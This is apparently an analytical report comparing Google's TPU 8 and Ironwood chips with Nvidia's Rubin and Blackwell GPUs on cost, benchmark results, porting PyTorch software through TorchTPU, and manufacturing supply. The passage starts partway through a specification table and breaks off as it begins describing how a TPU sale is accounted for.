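|---|---|---|---|
| **One chip** | | | |
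| Peak speed at FP4 (petaFLOPS) | 35 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM (GB) | 288 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 19,200 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| Time to read 100 GB of weights (milliseconds) | 5.2 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| Fast links to other chips (TB per second) | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| **One rack or pod** | | | |
| Active chips | 72 | 9,600 | 1,024 |
| Peak speed at FP4 (exaFLOPS) | 2.5 | 121 | 10.3 |
| HBM (TB) | 20.7 | 2,074 | 295 |

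Chip for chip, Nvidia is well ahead. A Rubin GPU has 2.8 times the peak speed of a TPU 8t and 2.9 times its memory bandwidth. It has 3.5 times the peak speed of a TPU 8i and 2.2 times its memory bandwidth. Running a model with 100 gigabytes of weights for one user, a single Rubin GPU could produce about 190 tokens a second, compared with 86 for the 8i.

Comparing a rack with a pod favours Google just as heavily. An 8t pod has 48 times the arithmetic speed of a Rubin rack and 100 times the memory, but it also has 133 times as many chips. An Nvidia customer could match the pod's peak speed by buying 48 racks, which contain 3,456 GPUs.

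Neither comparison includes price. Nvidia builds large, fast chips and links 72 of them tightly, while Google builds smaller chips and links thousands. The pod's main advantage is that each of its 9,600 chips keeps its 2.4 terabytes a second of link bandwidth throughout the pod. On Nvidia's system, the bandwidth available to each GPU falls by 85% when data leaves the rack. Ron Westfall of HyperFrame Research similarly argues in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* that an ordinary network unavoidably delays traffic between Nvidia racks.

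This matters most in pre-training, where developers using Nvidia's racks have to arrange the work to keep the heaviest traffic within groups of 72 GPUs.

Inference rarely needs so many chips for one copy of a model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 1,490 gigabytes at slightly over four bits per weight. Six Rubin GPUs could hold it, with some room left for users' key-value caches. A rack with 20.7 terabytes of memory can hold almost any current model, so the size of a pod helps less for inference.

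Delay between chips is harder to judge from specifications. A message may need many hops to cross a torus but only one within Nvidia's rack. Yet Ibarra, Shan and Nishball write that the delay on Blackwell's links was several times that on TPUs. They write that Rubin reduces this delay by having its GPUs exchange fewer messages to confirm a transfer.

### The cost of useful work

For a buyer, the important figure is the cost of a given amount of finished work:

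**cost per unit of work = hourly total cost of ownership ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved)**

The hourly total cost of ownership is the purchase price spread over the machine's life, plus the hourly cost of power, building, network and upkeep. Throughput, such as the tokens a system produces in an hour, is the system's peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed it achieves.

李 (2026), in *谷歌发布TPU 8tx和8i Max 加速挑战英伟达AI芯片主导地位*, cites an estimate by the analyst Mandeep Singh that TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs, with competitive throughput. Suppose a GPU system costs $100 an hour and completes 100 units of work, so each unit costs $1. A TPU system at a 30% discount costs $70 an hour, and its cost per unit depends on how much it completes:

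- 100 units: $0.70 each
- 85 units: $0.82 each
- 70 units: $1.00 each
- 60 units: $1.17 each

At that price, a TPU costs less than the GPU for the same amount of work only if it delivers more than 70% of the GPU's throughput on the buyer's own workload.

Singh doesn't specify which chips the estimate compares, or whether it refers to buying or renting. If it refers to the purchase price, the total cost falls by less than 30%, because a cheaper chip doesn't reduce the cost of electricity or buildings. If hardware makes up three quarters of the total, for example, a 30% discount on it saves 22.5% overall, and the break-even point rises to 77.5% of the GPU's throughput.

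The share of its peak performance that a chip achieves can vary greatly from one model to another. Ironwood's matrix unit is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, and part of it sits idle when matrices don't fill the grid. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B. In the step that relates each token to earlier ones, the model's matrices are only 128 numbers wide, so Ironwood can reach at most 50% of its peak. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a width of 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. GPUs divide matrices into smaller tiles and lose very little at either width.

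### Tests of Ironwood

The independent results published by November 2026 cover Ironwood, not TPU 8. In MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, companies submit the time their systems take to train a set of models to a fixed quality. Google (2026) published 10 results from Ironwood and from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs for the November 2026 round, almost seven months after TPU 8 launched.

SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark compares costs directly. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published results for Ironwood, the B200 and the B300 running Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model with 397 billion weights. All three chips used FP8, and each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The costs come from SemiAnalysis' cost model and apply to a large outside customer that buys TPUs from Google.

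| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens a second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 simultaneous requests (seconds) | 5.41 | 3.75 | 2.40 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

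Ironwood did best when serving many users slowly. At 20 tokens a second for each user, it had about 5% more throughput than either GPU and produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. But users waited longer for an answer to begin.

These results imply that Ironwood's hourly cost was 70% of the B200's, since it had 1.05 times the throughput and produced 1.50 times as many tokens per dollar (1.05 ÷ 1.50 = 0.70). This is the same 30% discount as in Singh's estimate, so the break-even point is again 70% of the GPU's throughput.

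At 100 tokens a second for each user, Ironwood was 19% cheaper per token than the B200, though the costs imply it had only about 86% of the throughput. At a response time of 20 seconds, it was 8% cheaper, with an implied throughput of about 76% of the B200's. At around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

By the same calculation, Ironwood cost 46% less per hour than the B300. The B300 was no faster than the B200 in this test because, as XPU.pub notes, its main improvement is in FP4, so customers who run it at FP8 pay for FP4 capacity they don't use.

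Nvidia's racks were stronger competition. They used disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips handles prefill and another handles decode, so operators can tune each group for its job. Google had long done this for its own Gemini models but had no fully optimised version for outside customers. In the middle range of response times, a GB300 rack with disaggregated serving did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood without it, even though SemiAnalysis used Google's own, lower cost for Ironwood.

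In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported tests of Ironwood with four models on AgentX, a more realistic benchmark based on recorded coding sessions in which the prompt grows as the session goes on.

| Model | Number format on Ironwood | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | FP8 | Ahead of the GB300 at FP8 at every speed, and level with it at FP4 |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X at FP8, but behind Nvidia at FP4 |
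| Kimi K3 | FP4 weights | Competitive with the GB300, and 1.15 to 2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | FP4 weights | Competitive with Nvidia's GPUs, for which Meta designed the model |

Ironwood can store weights in FP4 but has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, which is why Nvidia's chips beat it on GLM-5.2 when they use that format. Shan and colleagues say that Nvidia's FP4 version of the model gives slightly worse answers, so some customers may prefer FP8. TPU 8 has FP4 circuits, so it should not have this disadvantage.

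Nvidia responded to the first Qwen3.5 result by assigning engineers and AI agents to build a faster FP4 version for the GB300. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's first attempt was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood over most of the range, but they expect Nvidia could regain a slight lead at FP4. The table shows the two systems level, so the size of Ironwood's lead probably depends on the speed and on which version of Nvidia's software is used.

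These tests are less independent than they look. SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark, but companies that work with Google on TPU software submitted two of the four November results. Google's engineers and their partners spent hundreds of hours tuning Qwen3.5. Ibarra and colleagues also say it makes sense for Google to start with models whose matrices suit the TPU, so customers whose models suit it less well should expect worse results.

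The cost figures depend on a model that SemiAnalysis sells. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that some cloud companies use this model to work out what TPUs should cost before they negotiate with Google.

### Early results for Rubin

TPU 8 must compete with Rubin as well as Blackwell, and Rubin is considerably better. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs, published the first measurements of Rubin in July 2026. Running DeepSeek R1, a Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell GB200 rack.

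Ibarra, Shan and Nishball found that the GB200 result was from 2025, when Nvidia's software for it was much slower. They compared CoreWeave's Rubin figures with their own July 2026 results for the GB300. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200.

Rubin's lead is smaller per dollar because it costs more. SemiAnalysis puts the total cost of ownership at $3.57 per GPU-hour for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. At those costs, Rubin's tokens cost about a third less than the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about two thirds less at 200 to 250. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's measurements, which came from a pre-production rack.

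Nvidia has since made a much bigger claim. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia measured this itself, using the AgentX coding sessions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results.

Long sessions do suit Rubin's faster memory, but "up to" describes only the best case. In the July data, the largest gap with the GB300 was 5.4-fold, at a speed the older system could barely reach. The 30-fold figure may come from a similar extreme. Nvidia also claims a larger gain per dollar than per megawatt, which is odd because SemiAnalysis found the opposite.

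Throughput per megawatt matters most to companies that can't get more electricity. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and everything that supports it. No published test compares TPU 8 with Rubin on this measure.

### How cheap TPU 8 would have to be

The cost formula gives a rough estimate of the price at which TPU 8 would beat Rubin. The 8t has 36% of a Rubin GPU's peak speed. If both achieve the same share of their peak, the 8t is cheaper for training only if it costs less than 36% of Rubin's $3.57 an hour, or about $1.29. Memory bandwidth is a better guide for decode. The 8i has 45% of Rubin's bandwidth, so it would have to cost less than about $1.60 an hour.

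If the 8t cost 30% less per hour than a Rubin chip, it would still have to achieve nearly twice Rubin's share of peak performance to match Rubin's cost per unit of computation.

Ironwood's cost suggests that Google can charge much less. SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour, and its benchmark results imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer. If TPU 8 cost outside buyers that same $1.21, the 8t would be about 6% cheaper than Rubin per unit of peak arithmetic, and the 8i about 24% cheaper per unit of memory bandwidth.

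The true cost is probably higher, at least for the 8i, because it has 50% more HBM than Ironwood and HBM is scarce. Even a modest price increase would erase the 8t's 6% advantage, unless its pods keep the chips busier than Nvidia's racks do. That is possible in large training runs, because more of the traffic can use the fast links. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan expected the 8i to be competitive with Rubin but had not tested it.

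### Margins and price cuts

Nvidia has a lot of room to cut prices. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 its gross margin was 74.8%, almost the same as before the TPU 8 launch. If it cut its prices by 30%, it would still have a gross margin of 64%.

A cut of that size would make TPUs much less attractive. If hardware is three quarters of the total cost of ownership, a GPU that had cost $100 an hour would cost $77.50. A TPU at $70 would then need more than 90% of the GPU's throughput to cost less for the same work, instead of 70%. But Nvidia would lose 40% of its gross profit on every GPU it could have sold at full price, so it has good reason to offer discounts only to customers who might otherwise leave.

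There is some evidence that competition from TPUs lowers what Nvidia's customers pay, though it is a second-hand account of one analyst's claim. TBPN Digest summarises an interview in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that the availability of TPUs had saved OpenAI 30% on its Nvidia spending before OpenAI had installed any. If Nvidia has given such discounts, they haven't been widespread enough to show in its gross margin, which was higher in the October 2026 quarter than a year earlier, when it was 73.4%.

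李 reports that customers have reserved all of Google's available TPUs. This shortage gives Nvidia little reason to match Google's prices.

Google's own cost includes the profit of Broadcom and its other design partners, and outside buyers also pay Google's margin. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* reports that in the September test with 256 simultaneous requests, Ironwood produced 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the outside price and 76.7% more at Google's own cost. To match the B200's tokens per dollar, Ironwood needs about 60% of the B200's throughput at Google's own cost and 70% at the outside price.

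If Google gave up its whole margin, an outside buyer's hourly cost would fall from $1.21 to $1.03, or about 15%. Singh likewise says that Google earns a lower margin on TPUs than Nvidia does on GPUs. Nvidia could therefore afford deeper cuts in a price war over outside customers. Winning back Google's own work would be much harder, because an Ironwood server costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200 server, according to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*.

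### Newer and more versatile

Nvidia responds that it sells a better product. In its November results, it called Vera Rubin NVL72 the "most versatile and advanced computing platform ever built".

Nvidia's claim to be more advanced has some support, because it has been quicker to adopt shorter number formats. Ironwood was the first TPU with circuits for FP8, and by then Blackwell already had FP4. TPU 8 has now caught up on FP4, but Rubin can also store weights as 3-bit codes. Each code stands for one of eight values in a small table, which the GPU looks up as it multiplies. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball calculate that this would shrink Kimi K3 from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090, so the GPUs would have less to read for every token. Whether answers stay as accurate will depend on how well developers choose the values in the tables.

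Newer technology doesn't guarantee lower costs, however. Ironwood matched or beat Blackwell on cost in several of the tests above, even though it has no FP4 circuits.

Versatility is harder to include in a calculation of performance and cost. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that Nvidia designs for use in many companies' data centres, while Google designs TPUs mainly for itself and for experts who know them well. A Rubin GPU is almost three times as fast as a TPU 8t, so Dekate's claim that specialised chips will always outperform general-purpose ones is too strong. A specialised chip can still be cheaper or use less energy, but only on the work it suits.

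A GPU is a safer purchase for a company that doesn't know which models it will run in four years, because it handles awkward matrix sizes and can do the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. A large AI developer can design its models around the TPU, so it has less use for this flexibility.

Some customers buy both TPUs and Nvidia's chips. Jump Trading, a quantitative trading firm, has installed thousands of TPUs to train models for its research but still does most of its training on Nvidia's chips, 李 reports. Its chief technology officer, Alex Davies, says TPUs use less energy, which reduces costs on work where they perform as well as Nvidia's chips.

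## Moving AI software from Nvidia chips to TPUs

Before a company can save money with TPUs, it has to get its software running well on them. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's CUDA platform provides a way to program GPUs and a large collection of ready-made routines, and developers have been building on it since 2007. In *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？*, 刘 (2026) describes this as a major advantage for Nvidia, because a company that switches to other chips often has to pay to adapt its code.

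Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves. Most use PyTorch, a free library that Meta began in 2016 and handed to the Linux Foundation in 2022. *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位* (杨, 2026) cites an unattributed estimate that 85% of AI applications use PyTorch. GPUs were already the standard hardware for AI research when Meta began PyTorch, so its developers designed many of its features around them.

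New models also tend to run on Nvidia's chips first. vLLM and SGLang are the two main open-source programs for running language models. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that both programs' release-day support for new models focused on Nvidia, was passable for AMD, and did not yet include TPUs.

### From PyTorch to the chip

A PyTorch program is a series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch normally works in "eager" mode, running each operation as soon as it reaches that line of the program. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch looks up a kernel for each operation, which is a small program that runs on the accelerator. Nvidia's CUDA libraries contain kernels that its engineers have already tuned.

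Eager mode makes errors easy to find, because a developer can inspect every intermediate result. But it wastes memory bandwidth. Suppose a model applies three simple steps in a row to 1 gigabyte of numbers. In eager mode, each step reads a gigabyte and writes a gigabyte, so the chip moves 6 gigabytes. A single "fused" kernel that does all three steps moves only 2 gigabytes, because it reads the input once and writes the final result once.

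PyTorch's torch.compile command does this kind of fusion automatically. On a GPU, it records the operations as a graph, and a compiler called Inductor turns the graph into kernels, mostly in a language called Triton. Specialists write kernels by hand for the most demanding steps, such as attention, which relates each token to earlier ones.

On a TPU, Google's XLA compiler handles most of this work automatically, fusing operations and scheduling exchanges between chips to overlap with arithmetic. Until recently, most developers used XLA through Google's TensorFlow or JAX libraries. JAX programs consist of functions with explicit inputs and outputs, so the compiler can easily analyze the whole calculation. PyTorch programs are harder to analyze because they often change stored data as they run. When the code XLA generates is too slow, developers write TPU kernels by hand in a language called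 Pallas.

| | Nvidia GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Usual library | PyTorch | JAX, and more recently PyTorch |
| Running one operation at a time | Ready-made CUDA kernels | Small programs that XLA compiles and stores for reuse |
| Compiling a whole model | Inductor | XLA |
| Writing kernels by hand | CUDA or Triton | Pallas |

Standard PyTorch operations have equivalents on a TPU, so a compiler can translate them. Hand-written CUDA kernels are much harder to move because they are built around the GPU's memory and matrix units. Developers usually have to rewrite them in Pallas.

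Moving from one TPU generation to the next should be easier than moving from Nvidia chips. Gupta and Mugazambi say that code written for Ironwood in JAX, PyTorch or Keras (another library) also runs on TPU 8, and that XLA handles the new Boardfly layout. Customers may still need new Pallas kernels to take full advantage of the new circuits.

### How Google brought PyTorch to the TPU

Google's first attempt to run PyTorch on TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, came out in 2020. It collected operations into a graph instead of running them immediately, then passed the graph to the XLA compiler. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists PyTorch/XLA's faults: developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, compiling was very slow, and there was no real eager mode.

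*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) says that PyTorch/XLA also required every chip to run identical code. This was awkward because in many PyTorch programs one process does a little extra work, such as keeping a log. In a Hacker News discussion of TorchTPU, the user in-silico complained about undocumented behaviour and bugs, including training runs that silently froze after eight hours.

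A later tool, TorchAX, translated each PyTorch operation into JAX. vLLM used it to run PyTorch models that had no JAX version on TPUs. Because JAX needs explicit inputs and outputs, vLLM had to pass the key-value cache in and out of every step. Ibarra and colleagues say vLLM's translation layers caused many problems. SGLang's TPU version was a separate program built in JAX.

In mid-2025, Google began work on TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team. TorchTPU makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device, with no translation through JAX. In principle, a developer only has to change "cuda" to "tpu" in the program. Developers can still use torch.compile, which sends the graph to XLA instead of Inductor. TorchTPU also has a "fused eager" mode that combines operations while the program runs. Basile and colleagues say this mode is 50% to more than 100% faster than running operations one at a time.

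Google described TorchTPU publicly on 7 April 2026 and announced a preview of native PyTorch support with TPU 8 on 22 April. The software was still in private beta in early September. Google released the code on 20 October, a day after Amazon announced a similar tool for its Trainium chips. Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026) gives the version number as 0.2.0, which suggests the software is still at an early stage. However, Simpson says some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it in production.

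Google is working with Inferact and RadixArk, the companies behind vLLM and SGLang, to support TorchTPU in both programs. This lets the programs reuse much of their existing GPU code, including the parts that schedule and batch requests. Ibarra and colleagues expect this to make new models and features easier to add, though the fastest versions will still need kernels written for TPUs.

### What works unchanged, and what doesn't

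Simpson reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, run on TorchTPU without changes. TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations, including all the ones that the main types of neural network need. It also works with PyTorch's standard methods for spreading training over many chips.

This shows that common models run on TPUs, but not that they run fast. Simpson acknowledges that changing "cuda" to "tpu" won't bring a model to peak speed, because its matrix sizes and how it is divided among chips may suit GPUs better.

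智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports performance figures from Google. Google has tested training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, and has reached up to 52% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed when training Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese language model. Zenteiq.ai, an Indian AI company, more than quadrupled its inference throughput, though part of that gain may come from fixing a slow earlier setup. These results don't show how TPUs compare with GPUs on the same work.

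Ported programs tend to break when the size of the data changes during a run. XLA compiles a program for data of a fixed size, so a new size means compiling again. This causes little trouble in training, where developers can keep every batch the same size, but chatbot prompts vary widely in length. A common solution is to pad the data to one of a few standard sizes, but if a program pads a 1,100-token prompt to 2,048 tokens, nearly half of the positions it processes are empty.

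Some operations, such as picking out every entry in a list that meets a condition, produce a result whose size isn't known beforehand. The TPU then has to send the count to the host processor and wait. In April, Basile and colleagues said that reducing recompilation was a priority.

Seven months later, Andrey Lukyanenko, a developer who had ported a project from an Nvidia A100 GPU, still found that fixed sizes were the reliable option. *From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU* (Lukyanenko, 2026) describes moving a small transformer with 3.4 million weights that helps find short solutions to a puzzle similar to a Rubik's Cube. To get the program to run, Lukyanenko had to change "cuda" to "tpu" and also remove four practices common in GPU code. Two were operations with results of unpredictable size, and another was reading 12 performance figures back from the chip at every step.

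The first working version was much slower than the GPU:

| | Seconds per pass through the training data |
|---|---|
| One A100 | 142.7 |
| Four TPUs, first working version | 234.8 |
| Four TPUs, with fused eager mode | 176.5 |
| Four TPUs, with attention rewritten as well | 132 |

Fused eager mode required changing only one setting. It cut the time spent preparing training data from 61.3 milliseconds per step to 13.1, because the program did this work through many tiny operations.

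Attention was harder to fix. It took up about 90% of the model's running time on the TPU. Each chip reached 361 teraFLOPS when multiplying large square matrices but just 3 teraFLOPS in the model's attention step. The matrices in that step were so small that they filled only about 2.5% of the matrix unit.

The TPUs ended up 8% ahead, but this compared four chips from 2024 with one GPU from 2020. The model was also too small to test either chip's speed well, so the project is more useful as an example of what porting software to TPUs involves.

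Lukyanenko also moved the program that searches for solutions to TorchTPU. The program already had a version in JAX, Google's older software. At first the TorchTPU version was 5.7 times slower than the JAX version. After tuning, it was 25% faster on the same eight TPUs and found solutions of the same total length on six test puzzles. The work exposed a problem in how TorchTPU handled attention, which its developers fixed.

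Larger models can have a milder form of the same problem. Basile and colleagues often see attention matrices only 64 numbers wide, like those of gpt-oss. A developer planning a new model can choose a width that suits the TPU, but changing the width in an existing model requires retraining it. Padding the matrices with zeros only adds useless computation.

In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says the biggest gains come from designing the model, the kernels and the chip together, and he argues that Nvidia's advantage was never really about CUDA. DeepSeek, for example, shaped its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and Patel says TPUs struggle to run it. TorchTPU can't solve that kind of mismatch. But Google's Ironwood TPU was still competitive in November's AgentX tests on Muse Spark Open, which Meta had also designed for Nvidia's GPUs.

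### Tuning a model for production

A company that serves a model to millions of people needs much more than a working port. Google and its partners spent hundreds of hours on Qwen3.5, mostly making many small improvements. Ironwood needed those improvements to beat Nvidia's B200 on cost in tests.

One improvement involved the messages that tell each chip which experts should process which tokens. The TPU software had been sending the experts' identities and their weightings separately. Google combined them into one message, which saved about 80 microseconds per layer when tested on DeepSeek-V3. That model needs the exchange in 58 layers:

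58 × 80 microseconds = 4,640 microseconds, or about 4.6 milliseconds

A user receiving 100 tokens a second gets one every 10 milliseconds, so the saving is large.

Google also moved one kind of exchange between chips onto Ironwood's SparseCores. Throughput rose by 4% to 14% in tests with long prompts. But small exchanges ran slower there, so Google added a rule to keep those on the main cores. A compiler can translate a model correctly without making improvements like these.

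Ibarra and colleagues expect most of the existing Pallas kernels to transfer to TorchTPU with small changes, and they expect new models to become far easier to add once a handful are well tuned. In September, though, the software for outside customers still needed work on speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little compute and the full model checks them together. It also needed better ways to move key-value caches out of HBM when the chip is not using them.

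### Who has a reason to move

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the layer took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic says the layer lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

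Before Anthropic can choose where to run each job, its models must run well on every type of chip in the system, so it presumably has to maintain tuned software for each one. This lets it send work to whichever chip is cheapest or available. Anthropic has also arranged to use a large number of Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX, so it is not leaving Nvidia. OpenAI may be preparing for a similar mix of chips, as it is advertising for engineers to work on TPU compilers.

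A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that a port takes 500 hours of engineering at $150 an hour, or $75,000, and that it then cuts costs by 19%, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 in one of SemiAnalysis' tests.

| Yearly spending on GPUs | Yearly saving | Time to recover the cost of the port |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $19,000 | Almost 4 years |
| $1 million | $190,000 | About 5 months |
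| $10 million | $1.9 million | About 2 weeks |

The smallest customer would probably have changed its model or its chips before it recovered the money. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. A 19% saving on just $1 billion of computing would pay for more than 600 engineers for a year at the same rate, so Anthropic could afford to tune every new model for several chips, even if the work took far more than 500 hours each time.

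AI coding tools could lower the cost of moving software to TPUs for everyone. In Lukyanenko's project, two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote the code and measured where it was slow. Lukyanenko chose what to port and what to test, and judged the results. The project is good evidence that agents can take a small project from a slow first version to a competitive one, but Lukyanenko gives no cost or working time to compare with a port done by hand, so it doesn't show how much money they save. Google has also released a set of AI tools, the TPU agent suite, to help developers move their programs and fix errors.

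Coding agents probably help Google more than Nvidia, because much of Nvidia's protection from competitors comes from the cost of replacing existing code, which the agents reduce. Nvidia can also use them to make its own chips faster, as it did when it assigned engineers and AI agents to improve its Qwen3.5 software.

Smaller customers who use popular open models can switch more easily. Once Google and its partners have tuned a model in vLLM or SGLang, any customer can run it on TPUs without writing kernels. The table's $75,000 would then fall to the cost of testing the system and changing some settings. A company with its own unusual model benefits much less from this work, especially if it relies on hand-written CUDA kernels.

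Easier porting alone won't make every developer leave Nvidia, as 杨 points out. A small company may prefer to stay with chips that its staff already know and that new models support from the day they are released. Jump Trading has TPUs and the skills to use them, but still does most of its training on Nvidia's chips. Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November 2026, according to 刘. Even so few customers can matter to Nvidia if they include the largest buyers of computing power.

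## How TPUs are manufactured and sold

In 2026, Google could not get enough TPUs made. It was selling some to other companies, including competitors, while its own services were short of computing power.

### From design to finished rack

| Company | Work on TPUs |
|---|---|
| Google | Designs the chip's overall structure, the pod and the software |
| Broadcom | Turns Google's design into one that a factory can make, and supplies high-speed data circuits and networking parts |
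| Marvell and MediaTek | Newer partners, whose roles are mostly undisclosed |
| TSMC | Makes the chips and packages them with memory |
| SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Make HBM |

Broadcom will remain part of this chain for years. Verdict (2026) reports that Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a securities filing on 6 April 2026. Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs under the first agreement, and under the second it will provide networking and other components for Google's next AI racks until 2031.

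Broadcom, Google's TPU partner, also developed OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026). Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's chip team, previously worked on TPUs.

Google uses its own AI to speed up chip design, though the factory stages still take months. It lays out the chips with Gemini models and AlphaChip, a system that learns by trial and error how to arrange a chip's parts. Google says this has cut some tasks from weeks to hours, 刘 reports.

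TSMC makes the main chip on silicon wafers, while the memory makers build the HBM stacks in their own factories. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the chip and its memory on a base with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board, whose wiring is too coarse for HBM's many connections. Each TPU needs a chip, six or eight stacks of memory and a place on a packaging line, and a shortage of any one of these delays production.

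### Too little memory and too few factories

According to 李, Google is short of both memory and manufacturing capacity, like the rest of the industry. Nvidia depends on TSMC and the same three memory makers, so the two companies compete for parts as well as customers.

Scarce memory affects the mix of chips Google can make. Each 8t needs six stacks of HBM and each 8i needs eight, so 24 stacks are enough for four 8t chips or three 8i chips. A full 8t pod needs 57,600 stacks.

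Nvidia also gets more arithmetic out of each gigabyte. Dividing peak FP4 speed by memory gives:

- Rubin GPU: 35 petaFLOPS ÷ 288 gigabytes = 122 teraFLOPS per gigabyte
- TPU 8t: 12.6 petaFLOPS ÷ 216 gigabytes = 58 teraFLOPS per gigabyte
- TPU 8i: 10.1 petaFLOPS ÷ 288 gigabytes = 35 teraFLOPS per gigabyte

With the same amount of memory, Nvidia could therefore ship about twice as much peak computing power as Google could with the 8t. The comparison is rough because Rubin uses a newer, faster type of HBM, which is harder to make.

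Google has said that customers have reserved all its available TPUs. A Chinese account of the October earnings call held by Google's parent company, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), has a narrower version of this statement. In it, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that signed contracts covered all of Google's TPU inventory, meaning the parts and systems it holds for sale. Contracts would cover the whole inventory of any company that builds to order, even one with no shortage.

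Statements by Google's executives about the company's own services are better evidence of a shortage. In July, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that Google's AI models "continue to be supply constrained" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

Google has responded by looking for more suppliers. 李 writes that Vahdat's team is spreading its orders as widely as it can. In recent months Google has signed an agreement with Marvell, a Broadcom competitor, for some TPU work. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is reportedly involved too. William Tong, an analyst, thinks Google is probably also negotiating longer contracts to secure its supply.

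Marvell and MediaTek can't solve the shortage by themselves. Neither owns a chip factory or makes memory, and both rely on TSMC for their most advanced chips. They do give Google more engineers and a stronger position when it negotiates fees with Broadcom, and they may also have capacity reserved at TSMC.

Intel could give Google more manufacturing capacity. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's claim that Google's growing TPU volumes could push it to use Intel Foundry, the part of Intel that makes chips for other companies. Intel could either manufacture TPUs or package chips made by TSMC. Packaging would be easier to start with, because moving a chip to a different factory means reworking much of its design. Using Intel would not relieve the memory shortage.

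Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so the total doesn't show how many TPUs Google has secured.

### How a customer gets a TPU

Until 2026, outside customers could generally use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Google has since added several other ways to get access.

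| Route | Where the TPUs are | How Google earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Rental in Google Cloud | Mostly Google's data centres | Rent over the life of the contract |
| Direct sale | The customer's data centre | The price of the system, counted as revenue on delivery |
| Supply through Broadcom | Data centres arranged by the customer and its partners | Undisclosed, but probably a payment for Google's design |
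| Other cloud companies | The other company's data centres | Payments from that company, on mostly undisclosed terms |

**Direct sale.** Pichai announced direct sales of TPUs on 29 April 2026, a week after the TPU 8 launch, saying in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google would begin delivering them to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". Google made the first deliveries in the second quarter.

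These customers buy a "TPU system", which Kurian describes in Haranas (2026), *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking assembled together. Selling these parts together makes technical sense, since much of the TPU's advantage comes from the links between chips.

On the July call, Alphabet (2026) explained how a sale moves through its accounts. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, described three stages:

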